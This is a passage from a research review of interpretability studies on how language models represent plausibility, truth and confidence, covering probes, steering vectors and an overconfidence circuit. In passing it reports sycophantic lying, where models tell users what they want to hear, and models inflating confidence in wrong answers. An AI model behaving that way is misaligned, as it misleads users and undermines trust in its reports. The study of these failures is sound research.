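For n pairs, with r⁺ for the activation of the plausible sentence and r⁻ for that of the implausible one, the direction is

v = (1/n) × Σ (r⁺ − r⁻)

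This equals the average plausible activation minus the average implausible one, so researchers call it a difference of means. To classify a new pair, they project each activation onto v by taking the dot product, and the sentence with the larger result counts as the more plausible:

r₁ · v > r₂ · v means that sentence 1 is the more plausible

As an invented example, suppose each activation is two numbers. Chilling a drink with ice gives (5, 2) and with fire (1, 1), while baking a cake in an oven gives (6, 1) and in a freezer (2, 2). Subtracting the implausible activation from the plausible one in each pair gives (4, 1) and (4, −1), which average to (4, 0). The second number varies between sentences for other reasons, and its differences cancel in the average. If washing hair with shampoo then gives (4, 3) and with a rainbow (2, 5), their dot products with (4, 0) are 16 and 8, so the plausible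 sentence scores higher.

Instead of averaging, many researchers fit a logistic regression to find the boundary that best separates the two groups. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue that this can give a direction that classifies well but differs from the one the model uses. If a second property, such as topic, overlaps with the one under study, the regression's boundary tilts to avoid interference from it. In their experiments, the difference between the groups' means classified about as accurately, and changing activations along it had more effect on the model's output.

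Step 5 matters most because, with thousands of numbers in each activation, some direction will separate almost any two small groups of sentences. Kauf and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in logistic probes for plausibility. Probes trained on active sentences did poorly on passive ones, with accuracy below chance in early layers. Probes trained on both kinds worked well on both. The activations therefore contained a signal that didn't depend on grammar, but training on active sentences alone hadn't isolated it.

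### Directions between kinds of event

Lepori and colleagues used differences of means to look for what they call modal difference vectors. Each vector separates two of Hu and colleagues' four categories: probable (ice), improbable (snow), impossible (fire) and inconceivable ("yesterday"). Each model has six vectors, one for each pair of categories. They chose the layer for each vector by repeatedly fitting the vector on four-fifths of the items and testing it on the rest.

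They applied this method to eleven models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They took the vectors from Hu and colleagues' items and tested them on three other data sets:

| Test set | Categories | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Goulding and colleagues | probable, improbable, impossible | Impossibility for reasons beyond physics, such as biology |
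| Vega-Mendoza and colleagues | probable, improbable, inconceivable | Associated words in the inconceivable sentences |
| Kauf and colleagues | probable, improbable, inconceivable | The same words in a different order |

For comparison, they classified the pairs by sentence probability, by random directions, and by the main directions in which activations vary across ordinary text. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the modal difference vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every testable pair of categories, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat the other two baselines on average.

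Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' sentences are the most informative because Michaelov and colleagues drew their English pairs from the same source. In one pair, scientific research is funded by either a traveler or a microscope. The microscope version systematically had the higher sentence probability, but the vectors reliably picked out the traveler version. The activations therefore contained the information needed to reject the microscope.

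None of the three test sets contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so the vector between those two categories was never tested on new data. The labels also differ between studies. Kauf and colleagues label a laptop buying a teacher as impossible, while Lepori and colleagues label it as inconceivable. Only Goulding and colleagues' sentences test whether the directions for physical impossibility carry over to other kinds, and that is the kind of impossibility that matters most for skepticism.

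In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the results were worse and more mixed. The probability of the words separated probable sentences from inconceivable ones better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues had derived the vectors from sentences with an abstract noun where a physical object belongs, such as a cake baked inside a sigh. The small models had no single direction that also covered sentences about laptops buying things. A search for a skepticism circuit in a very small model might fail because the model has no general estimate of plausibility.

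The distinctions also emerged in a consistent order. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Lepori and colleagues found this order as models got larger, as layers got deeper, and as OLMo-2-7B trained for longer. An early layer might therefore distinguish ice from fire but treat snow and fire alike. Any component that lowers confidence more for fire than for snow would need input from a layer that already distinguishes the two.

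### Staying awake for five years

A skepticism circuit would have a harder task than choosing the more plausible of two sentences, because a claim usually appears without a more plausible version to compare it with. The circuit would need a graded estimate of plausibility for each sentence on its own.

Lepori and colleagues tested this by predicting how people classify individual sentences. They projected each sentence onto three of the vectors (probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable). They then trained a logistic regression on these coordinates to predict the share of people who chose each answer, always leaving the sentence being predicted out of the training data. They repeated this with sentence probability as the only input.

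For Goulding and colleagues' sentences, the answer was whether an event is possible. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Event | Share of people saying "possible" | Prediction from the vectors | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
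| Cleaning a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The sentences about staying awake differ by one common word, and each ends in an ordinary time phrase. Their probabilities are nearly the same, though slightly higher for "five days" than for "five hours". The vectors rank the sentences correctly by plausibility and place "five days", which people disagreed about, in the middle.

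The regression learned from people's answers how far along each direction "possible" ends, so these numbers partly reflect human judgment and are not the model's own confidence that the event is possible. But the regression could not have given different answers for hours and years unless the activations differed in a way that also held for other sentences. The five rows are illustrations from one model, but the vectors also gave better predictions than the baselines across all the human data sets. Two of those baselines also had three coordinates, so the advantage doesn't come only from having more inputs.

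The example also shows why researchers' category labels are a crude standard. When Hu and colleagues asked people to sort their items, participants gave improbable events the intended label in only 55% of responses and called them probable in 36%. A probe that matched the labels perfectly would separate probable from improbable events more sharply than people do.

### What the steering test shows

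Lepori and colleagues also ran a small steering test to check that the vectors influence what a model writes. They gave Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B 30 sentence openings, such as "Someone measured the furniture using a", and added a modal difference vector to the residual stream at every position as the models wrote continuations. Multiplying the vectors by five worked better than multiplying them by three.

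Without steering, Gemma wrote about measuring the furniture with a tape measure or a ruler. Steering towards the impossible produced a telescope and a microscope instead, and steering towards the inconceivable produced "word". The researchers then used the unsteered model to measure how surprising the generated text was. Text generated without steering was the least surprising, followed by text steered towards the improbable, the impossible and then the inconceivable.

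This is weak evidence that the directions control plausibility. The score is again based on token probability, which the rest of the study shows to be a poor measure. Damaged text would also raise the score, and some of the output contained stray formatting code or nonsense, such as treating a wound with a "French" or a "3". The baseline was no steering. Adding random vectors of the same size would have shown how much of the surprise came from disturbing the model. The order of the three conditions is stronger evidence, but the vector between more distant categories may be longer and therefore do more damage at the same multiplier.

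The individual continuations are also mixed. When steered towards the inconceivable, Llama still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat, and steering towards the improbable often changed little. Lepori and colleagues reasonably call the evidence preliminary. The directions probably have some effect on what a model writes, but neither model was asked whether it believed a claim.

### Is it a direction for truth?

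Many researchers have looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. If it is the same as the direction for plausibility, the hypothesized skepticism circuit, which runs from claim to plausibility to confidence, would have one fewer step, because the model's internal estimate of plausibility would already be its confidence in the claim.

Marks and Tegmark's study is the usual starting point. They gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and fitted a difference of means, θ, between true and false statements. For an activation x, the probe's estimate that the statement is true is

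p = σ(θ · x)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The method is the same as for plausibility, with different labels.

"The Geometry of Truth" tries to separate truth from probable wording by using statements with and without "not". For plain statements that place a city in a country, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the sentence. For the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. A probe trained only on the plain statements might detect the close association between Paris and France instead of truth. Training on both kinds counters this, because the closely associated country makes a plain statement true but a negated one false.

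Negation doesn't separate truth from plausibility, however. "Paris is not in France" is false, and it also fits badly with what is generally known. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements about facts the models had very likely learned, and false statements of that kind are nearly always implausible too. Their truth direction could therefore be a plausibility direction, and testing it on the city statements wouldn't show the difference. Lepori and colleagues' sentences have the opposite limitation. "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" describes no particular event, so it is hard to call it true or false.

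The most direct evidence that a model can represent the two separately comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). For each of 15 historical characters, the researchers collected false statements that the character would have believed and others, on similar topics, that the character would have rejected. Darwin and his contemporaries, for example, would have believed that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A linear probe in Llama 3.3 70B distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to that of a probe for truth, with a cosine similarity of −0.003 (1 would mean the same direction). The truth probe gave average scores of −1.10 to the falsehoods that the characters would have believed, −0.97 to those they would have rejected, and +0.41 to true statements that they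 would have accepted. The researchers placed each statement in the user's turn, so this is evidence about claims put to a model, not about its own answers.

If the truth probe measured how sensible a statement sounds, it should have favoured the old theories over claims that were already absurd in 1882, but it did not. However, an educated Victorian would have found different claims plausible than a modern reader does. The aether is a famous mistake, and a model may treat it as one. Every statement in the comparison was also false, so the second probe had no reason to use a truth direction, even if what the two probes measure overlaps elsewhere. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that truth probes may track something related to truth, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear.

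Their role-play experiments show that the reading also depends on context. When a prompt told the model to be one of the characters, scores at one layer fell by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would reject but only by 0.91 for those the character would believe. A truth probe applied to a claim in a conversation may partly reflect the point of view the conversation has set up.

There may not be a single truth direction to compare with. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. The probes mostly carried over from one domain to another but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. They removed directions one at a time and found some that served all domains, some that served only one, and some that served a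 few. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only some models have a consistent truth direction, depending on how capable they are.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) is more critical, and reports that common linear classifiers don't capture a reliable direction for truth. It recommends labeling a statement true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise. Most claims that call for skepticism fall into the third group. A model can't know whether a user's friend chilled a drink with snow, but a probe trained only on true and false statements has to classify the claim as one or the other. It would most naturally rely on plausibility, which would also explain why Slocum and colleagues' truth probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true, but not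 the most egregious ones.

### Claims that would separate the two

To tell the directions apart, researchers need claims where truth and plausibility disagree. Examples from earlier experiments fill all four combinations:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Bakers heat the oven to 350°F for cakes | Divorce exists only in technically advanced societies |
| Surprising | In Malaysia, a man's wife goes to jail with him for his drunkenness | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

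The Malaysia and divorce claims can distinguish a truth direction from a plausibility direction, because a truth direction should rank the Malaysia claim higher and a plausibility direction should rank the divorce claim higher. This test works only if the model has learned whether each claim is true, which researchers would have to check beforehand. The cake and gravity claims can't distinguish the two directions, because both should rank the cake claim higher.

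With enough such claims, a regression can show what a direction measures. Let s be a claim's projection onto the direction, T its truth (1 or 0), P its plausibility as rated by people who don't know the answer, and W its log-probability as a sentence:

s = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃W

A pure truth direction would have a large β₁ and the other two coefficients near zero, while a pure plausibility direction would have a large β₂ and the others near zero. A mixture is more likely, because plausibility is useful evidence of truth when the model's information about a fact is uncertain.

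A second test would be to train a truth probe on plausible claims and measure how much accuracy it loses on surprising ones. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports a similar test for grammar. Probes trained to detect grammatical errors in plausible sentences lost only 1.06 percentage points on average when the sentences were implausible, which suggests that the models represent grammar and plausibility mostly separately. If a truth probe lost 20 points in the same test, that would suggest it had been relying on plausibility.

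A third test uses events from after the training cutoff, which a model can't have memorized. If a supposed truth direction still ranks these events by plausibility much as people do, it is probably measuring plausibility.

The plausibility direction needs its own check, because a claim can be plausible even when the event it mentions is not. For example, "Nobody has ever chilled a drink with fire" is a reasonable claim about an impossible event. If the direction gives this sentence a low score, the score reflects the combination of drinks and fire rather than the claim. A skepticism circuit that used this direction as input would rate the denial as doubtful as the claim that someone has chilled a drink with fire.

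### One scale or several

The formula for a skepticism circuit, L = a − b × i, treats implausibility as one number. If models represented it that way, the average activations for ice, snow, fire and "yesterday" would lie along a line. The vectors between neighbouring categories would all point the same way, and any one of them would be enough to place a sentence on that line. Four averages can differ in at most three independent directions, so Lepori and colleagues needed only three of their six vectors as coordinates.

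Removing any one of the three made predictions of how people sort events into four categories significantly worse. It did not significantly worsen predictions for the simpler choice between possible and impossible, or between nonsense and sense. So a single scale may be a fair approximation for a coarse question, but it loses information about finer distinctions.

This result alone doesn't prove that the model has three separate scales. Three noisy measurements of a single scale could also predict better than one, just as three thermometers in a room give a better estimate than one. Stronger evidence is that each vector has a different pattern of correlations. Positions along the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely an event was and more weakly with everything else. The impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with how easy a sentence was to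 picture. The improbable–impossible vector correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, whether the sentence made sense, and grammar.

Kauf and colleagues' probe results also suggest that models have more than one signal for plausibility. A probe trained on impossible events, such as a laptop making a purchase, was less accurate on unlikely ones, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. Probes trained on unlikely events did about equally well on both. The impossible sentences probably offer an easy cue, because they put an object in a role that needs a living thing. A probe that relies on this cue can't use it when both participants are people.

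For a skepticism circuit, the simplest adjustment is to give each step its own slope:

L = a − b₁ × i₁ − b₂ × i₂

Here i₁ is how unusual an event is, and i₂ is how far it goes beyond what is possible. A component might affect only b₂, lowering confidence in the fire claim but not in the ice or snow claims. Researchers who averaged over all implausible claims would report a general effect on skepticism, even though the component responds only to impossibility. To avoid this mistake, they would need to measure the step from ice to snow separately from the step from snow to fire. The probable–improbable vector is the best place to start because it most closely matches what people mean by "likely" and because most false claims in a model's input in practice describe possible events.

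## How does a model arrive at the confidence it states?

A model seems to have formed much of its confidence estimate by the time it finishes an answer, before anyone asks how sure it is. That estimate contains more information than the probability of the words in the answer. Other components of the model can inflate the estimate before it is reported, and many small models report near-maximum confidence whatever they answer. Nearly all of this evidence concerns models' confidence in their own answers, but it covers the last part of the hypothesised chain, from internal estimate to response, in more detail than any study of claims does.

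### On request or in advance

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested two hypotheses about verbal confidence, the confidence a model states in words or as a number. Under just-in-time computation, the model computes its confidence only when asked, by going back to the question and the answer. Under cached retrieval, it computes its confidence as it finishes the answer, stores the result in the residual stream, and retrieves it when asked.

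Most of the experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, on trivia questions. After Gemma answered the questions, the researchers showed it each question and its answer in a new prompt. The prompt continued with a line break and instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:", and the model then named a class.

Attention heads can bring in information only from earlier tokens, so at the line break after the answer, the model has access to the whole answer but not to the instructions that follow. If there is an estimate of confidence at that point, the model can't have computed it in response to those instructions.

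Gemma's ratings were moderately informative. It answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for uninformative ratings and 1 for ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

The researchers intervened at the line break and at the final colon, and used the token just after the line break as a control. The table gives the layers where each intervention had its largest effect.

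| Experiment | Line break after the answer | Final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 21–25 | 30–35 |
| Patching | 25 | after 30 |
| Ablation | 25 | after 30 |
| Swapping between questions | 26 | later than at the line break |
| Blocking attention | 22–28 (access to the answer) | 30–36 (access to the line break) |

The line break always matters in earlier layers than the colon, as expected if the model stores an estimate at the line break and later moves it to the colon.

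### Changing the stored estimate

The researchers built a steering vector from the difference of means between 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". They used only correct answers, so the vector can't simply separate right from wrong. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering also worked at the answer's last token, but had no effect at its first token or at the colon just before the answer.

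The stronger of the two main steering settings pushed activations slightly outside their natural range. The steered activations had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.995 with the originals, while 90% of natural pairs fell between about 0.998 and 1. Steering the control token moved its activations about as far without changing the ratings, so the size of the shift alone doesn't seem to explain the effect.

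In the patching experiment, the researchers first hid the answer from the model by replacing the input for each answer token with an average from other questions, and Gemma's confidence dropped to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered almost all of it, but this was bound to happen because the model converts that activation directly into its rating.

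Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route to a rating, but not the only one. "Dominant" is a strong word for a route that restores a modest 24%, although they expected only partial recovery because the hidden answer still affected every other token.

The researchers used ablation to test whether the model's confidence ratings depend on these activations. They replaced the activation at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases, which removes whatever was specific to the question. This partly disrupted the ratings, as did the same replacement at the final colon. Replacing the activation at the control token had no effect.

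All of these results could arise if the line break held information about the answer's content and later layers worked out the confidence from that. To test this, the researchers copied the activation at the line break from one question into another. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and one from a high-confidence question raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much smaller effects. This is probably the most convincing experiment, because the two questions were on different subjects and only the level of confidence carried over.

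### The route to the output

The researchers then blocked attention between particular tokens to see how the estimate passes between them. When they blocked attention from the final colon to the question or the answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than when they blocked its attention to the control token. The model therefore doesn't seem to compute its confidence at the colon by attending back to the answer.

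Cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect either, which seemed to count against cached retrieval. However, more than a hundred tokens of instructions lay between the two, and any of them could have passed the information on. The researchers shortened the instructions to a single line asking for a digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, and cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%.

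Another test with the long prompt shows how much of the information passes through the line break. When no later token could attend to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. Letting only the line break attend to it reduced this to 40%. Much of the information therefore reaches the output through other tokens, some of which come after the request for a rating. A weaker version of the just-in-time hypothesis could still be true: the model may compute part of its confidence while processing the instructions. Kumaran and colleagues rule out that this happens at the final colon, but not that it happens at the tokens before it.

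### More than the probability of the words

A model's stated confidence might simply reflect how probable the answer's tokens were when the model produced them. To test this, the researchers summarised those probabilities in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the highest. Together, these summaries explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings. A linear probe on the line break at layer 40 explained a further 38%. That figure depends on how the researchers fitted the probe, since another analysis at the same token reached about 75%, but both figures are well above 10%.

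Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the stored estimate is a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (0.75), so whatever else goes into the ratings does not make them more accurate.

A model's stated confidence may depend partly on how plausible the answer is. If a question asks for an occupation and the answer names a board game, the model might detect the mismatch even when the words were easy to produce. The study did not vary plausibility, so this is only a possibility.

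The probes also read confidence from the control token, where the interventions had no effect. A researcher who relied on probes alone might have misidentified the token where the model stores its estimate.

### Other prompts, subjects and models

The line break played the same role when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100, and when it answered mathematics problems or multiple-choice exam questions. It also played this role in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had a weaker effect.

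The results were less clear for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching the line break restored a substantial part of its confidence, and swaps changed its ratings, mostly upwards. But ablating the line break had no effect. Probes found information about confidence building up through the written reasoning and peaking at its last token, so the model may have had other copies of that information to use. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence cases to study.

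Newer models typically reason at length, so Magistral may be the better guide to them. If they spread an estimate over many tokens, ablating any single token might not change the output even though the model uses the estimate.

### A circuit that inflates confidence

While Kumaran and colleagues looked for where confidence is stored, Zhao and colleagues looked for the components that make models overconfident. They used two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then scored their confidence from 0 to 99.

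To search for a circuit, they needed a single number that changes smoothly with the model's activations. They used the gap between the logits of high and low scores at the end of the prompt:

D = (1/6) × Σ z(h) − (1/6) × Σ z(l)

Here z is the logit of a score's first token, h runs over the high scores 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and l runs over the low scores 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Changes in D correlated with changes in the score the model gave (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama).

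They then collected questions the model had answered wrongly and made two prompts for each, one with the model's answer and one with the true answer. The prompts were otherwise identical, so any difference in D came from the answer.

Testing half a million connections one at a time would take far too long. The researchers estimated the effect of each connection with a method called edge attribution patching. For a connection from component a to component b, the score is

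score(a → b) = [out(a, own answer) − out(a, true answer)] × average gradient of D with respect to the input of b

The bracket measures how much a's output differs between the prompts, and the gradient measures how sensitive D is to b's input. A connection scores highly only if both are large. The gradient is an average over five steps between the two prompts, because a gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important component.

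The circuit consists of the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, and removing them cut D by 74% to 79% in the four combinations of model and data set that the researchers tested. For Qwen on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, D fell by 7.92 from a starting value of 10.05. Zhao and colleagues got a similar drop, 8.50, when they inserted the true answer in a control experiment, so the circuit seems to carry most of the difference between the two prompts.

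In Qwen, the circuit consists mainly of MLP layers in the last third of the model. In Llama, an attention head in layer 14 had the largest effect. Some early MLP layers in Llama also scored highly, but replacing their activations one at a time changed nothing, so they probably just pass information along. The important components overlap in what they do. For Qwen on PopQA, the separate effects of the top ten add up to about 20.3, but replacing all ten at once lowered D by only 8.5.

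The circuit is fairly stable. At least eight of the top ten components recurred across data sets, and six to eight remained when the researchers reworded the confidence question. A larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, had a similar circuit in its middle and late MLP layers.

### What the choice of cases means

Inserting the true answer sometimes lowered confidence, sometimes raised it, and sometimes made little difference. Zhao and colleagues searched for their circuit only in cases where confidence fell sharply, because effects in opposite directions would have cancelled out in the average.

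This is a sensible way to get a clear signal, but it limits the finding. The circuit explains only why a model is sometimes more confident in its own wrong answer than in the truth. When the researchers repeated the search on cases where the truth raised confidence, they found a different circuit made up mostly of attention heads. None of its top ten components were among the original circuit's top ten. The model apparently has a separate mechanism for recognising a better answer.

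Even "overconfidence" may be too specific a name for the circuit. In the control experiment with the occupation of Henry Feilden and many similar questions, replacing the model's answer with an unrelated one lowered D about as much as replacing it with the correct one. The circuit may therefore be defined by the contrast between the model's answer and any other answer. If so, it raises confidence in whatever the model would have said anyway, and the model looks overconfident because the researchers selected questions that it answered incorrectly.

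### Does the intervention improve the scores?

Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the ten strongest components while the models scored their answers, and report large gains in calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. They either ablated the components, fixing each one's activation at its average for every question, or steered them, subtracting a fraction of the average difference between the own-answer and true-answer activations.

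They used two measures, both lower for better scores. For calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. These are some of the results for PopQA:

| Model | Intervention | Calibration error | Brier score |
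|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | steering at 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | steering at 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | steering at 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

A calibration error of 0.018 looks like excellent self-knowledge, but a model can achieve it by giving every answer the same score. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right and states 20% confidence each time. Its calibration error is zero, yet the scores are no help in finding the 20 right answers. For a constant confidence c and an accuracy p,

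calibration error = |c − p|

Brier score = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

With Llama's ablation results of 0.018 and 0.161, these equations give an accuracy of about 20%. (They also allow 80%, but a model that is right 80% of the time can't be overconfident by 57 points.) Llama's results at steering strengths of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give almost exactly the same accuracy, as one would expect if Llama stated nearly the same confidence for everything.

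Qwen's results before any intervention provide a separate estimate of its accuracy. Its average stated confidence was 66.1% and its calibration error was 49.2 points, which puts its accuracy near 17% if it was overconfident throughout. At a steering strength of 0.8, both of its measures were 0.170. A model with 17% accuracy would get those figures if it stated zero confidence in every answer.

Moderate steering did better. A model that gives every answer the same confidence can't get a Brier score below p(1 − p), where p is its accuracy. That minimum is 0.14 for Qwen and 0.16 for Llama, if Llama's accuracy is 20%. At a steering strength of 0.5, Qwen reached 0.130 and Llama 0.146, so their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Llama's confidence seems to have lost most of that information at the settings with the lowest calibration error. Zhao and colleagues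 don't report AUROC, which would measure the separation directly.

The interventions lower inflated confidence, which supports the claim that these components help produce it. They are weaker evidence that, without the inflation, a model's confidence would distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts the scores afterwards without changing the model, achieved an even lower calibration error, 0.008, for Llama on the same data set. Tests of skepticism could easily mislead in a similar way, because an intervention that made a model state 20% confidence in every claim would seem to reduce gullibility if most of the test claims were false.

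### When almost every answer gets 95%

Inflated scores are common in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to state their confidence as a percentage. Six stated at least 95% confidence in more than 87% of the answers with a readable score, and two never gave a low score in over 500 trials. Having the models choose from ten verbal confidence classes instead didn't help and disrupted their answers.

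Model size alone doesn't explain the confidence a model states. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B used the middle of the scale often enough that the researchers took their low-confidence cases from "Unlikely" and their high-confidence cases from "Likely". The much larger Magistral stated confidence near the top of the scale. Prompt wording and question difficulty also matter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy in its main comparison, but on easier benchmarks stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability. When the researchers paraphrased the prompt, Mistral-7B almost stopped giving readable scores on three of the five data sets.

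A model can state 95% confidence in every answer and still contain information about which answers are right. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) measured this in Gemma 3 4B, which gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 for predicting which answers were correct, barely above chance. The uncertainty in its first-token probabilities scored 0.701, and linear probes on its activations scored from 0.619 to 0.837.

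Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers to a question had been right. The planned version of the experiment failed because it left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so almost every training example showed high confidence. After Cacioli put those questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled confidence values stayed at 0.501. This successful version was not planned in advance and needs replication. The training also reduced the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7% and led it to state either 5% or 95% confidence on nearly every question.

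A search for skepticism that relies on stated scores can completely miss a graded response. If a model outputs 95% for the ice, snow and fire claims, its internal confidence may still differ between them. If it outputs 95% for ice and 5% for both snow and fire, it may be rounding a smooth scale to two values. The logits behind the scores are more informative in both cases, which is a good reason to use a measure like D.

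A model's internal signal for being right may also be separate from its signal for sounding sure. Cacioli cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that activations encode calibration and stated confidence along linear directions at right angles to each other. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) also treat expressed uncertainty as a linear feature in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, and Zhao and colleagues note that Ji and Yu's team intervened on this feature to reduce false statements. If one direction controls how uncertain a model sounds, shifting the activations along it could make the model express doubt about any claim, including the one about ice.

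### Neurons that flatten the prediction

Some components regulate a model's confidence in the next token but have no obvious connection to the confidence the model states. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which sit in the last MLP layer and make the whole next-token prediction more or less certain.

Entropy neurons can lower a model's confidence indirectly. Just before a model computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation. Entropy neurons add to the stream in directions that have almost no effect on any logit. This makes the stream larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it, including the parts that determine the logits. Suppose two possible next tokens have logits of 4 and 2, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12% if there are no others.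 If an entropy neuron halves the logits to 2 and 1, the first token is still the most likely, but its probability falls to 73% and the other's rises to 27%.

Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA2 7B. In GPT-2 Small, they studied repeated passages, where the model becomes very confident of each next word. When they kept one neuron from rising above its average level, the entropy of the predictions, which measures their uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been acting as a hedge, slightly raising the model's loss when it was right and preventing large losses when it was confidently wrong. They also describe token frequency neurons, which shift predictions towards or away from each word's overall frequency.

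An entropy neuron would not make a model state a lower confidence score. It would make the model less certain which score to write. But it could mislead a search that measures claim confidence as the difference between the logits for "true" and "false". Shrinking all logits by a factor k turns the formula for skepticism into

L = k × (a − b × i)

With k at one half, confidence of 95% in an ordinary claim falls to about 81%, and confidence of 5% in an absurd one rises to about 19%. Removing the neuron would make confidence fall more steeply with implausibility, so a researcher might conclude that the neuron suppresses skepticism, even though it has nothing to do with plausibility. The researcher could catch this mistake by checking whether removing the neuron also sharpens predictions about unrelated text.

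### From the model's answers to other people's claims

In both Kumaran's and Zhao's experiments, the answer that the model rates is already in the prompt. The same is true in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which links confidence to whether a model declines to answer. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because the same tokens in the same order produce the same activations whoever supplied them. That is true only if everything before the answer is also the same. Their prompt opens with a sentence about an answer that the model "previously provided". That sentence is absent when a model answers for the first time. The experiments therefore show that an estimate exists before the model is asked for a rating, but they are less direct evidence that the model forms it while answering.

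If the model is evaluating an answer that it finds in its prompt, the result is weaker evidence about how it judges its own answers but more relevant to how it judges claims. It might evaluate a user's claim in the same way and store the result at the full stop or line break that ends the claim, which is where researchers usually place their probes for truth and plausibility. Neither study tested this by telling the model that the answer came from somebody else, so the estimate could depend on whether the answer is labelled as the model's own.

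The overconfidence circuit is less promising. Most claims from users and documents differ from what the model would have said, as the replacement answers did in Zhao and colleagues' control experiment. If the circuit handled these claims in the same way, it would lower confidence in nearly all of them, largely regardless of how plausible they were. The estimate that Gemma stores at the line break is a better candidate because it seems to depend on how well an answer fits the question, though Kumaran and colleagues did not check whether it is lower for an absurd wrong answer than for a reasonable one.

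## Is doubt a mechanism of its own or a by-product of failed recall?

Language models have a mechanism that makes them hesitate over names they don't recognise. In at least one model, it seems to act before the model tries to recall any facts, so it is more than a by-product of failed recall. However, the evidence comes from unfamiliar names, and it is unclear whether the mechanism also responds to implausible claims.

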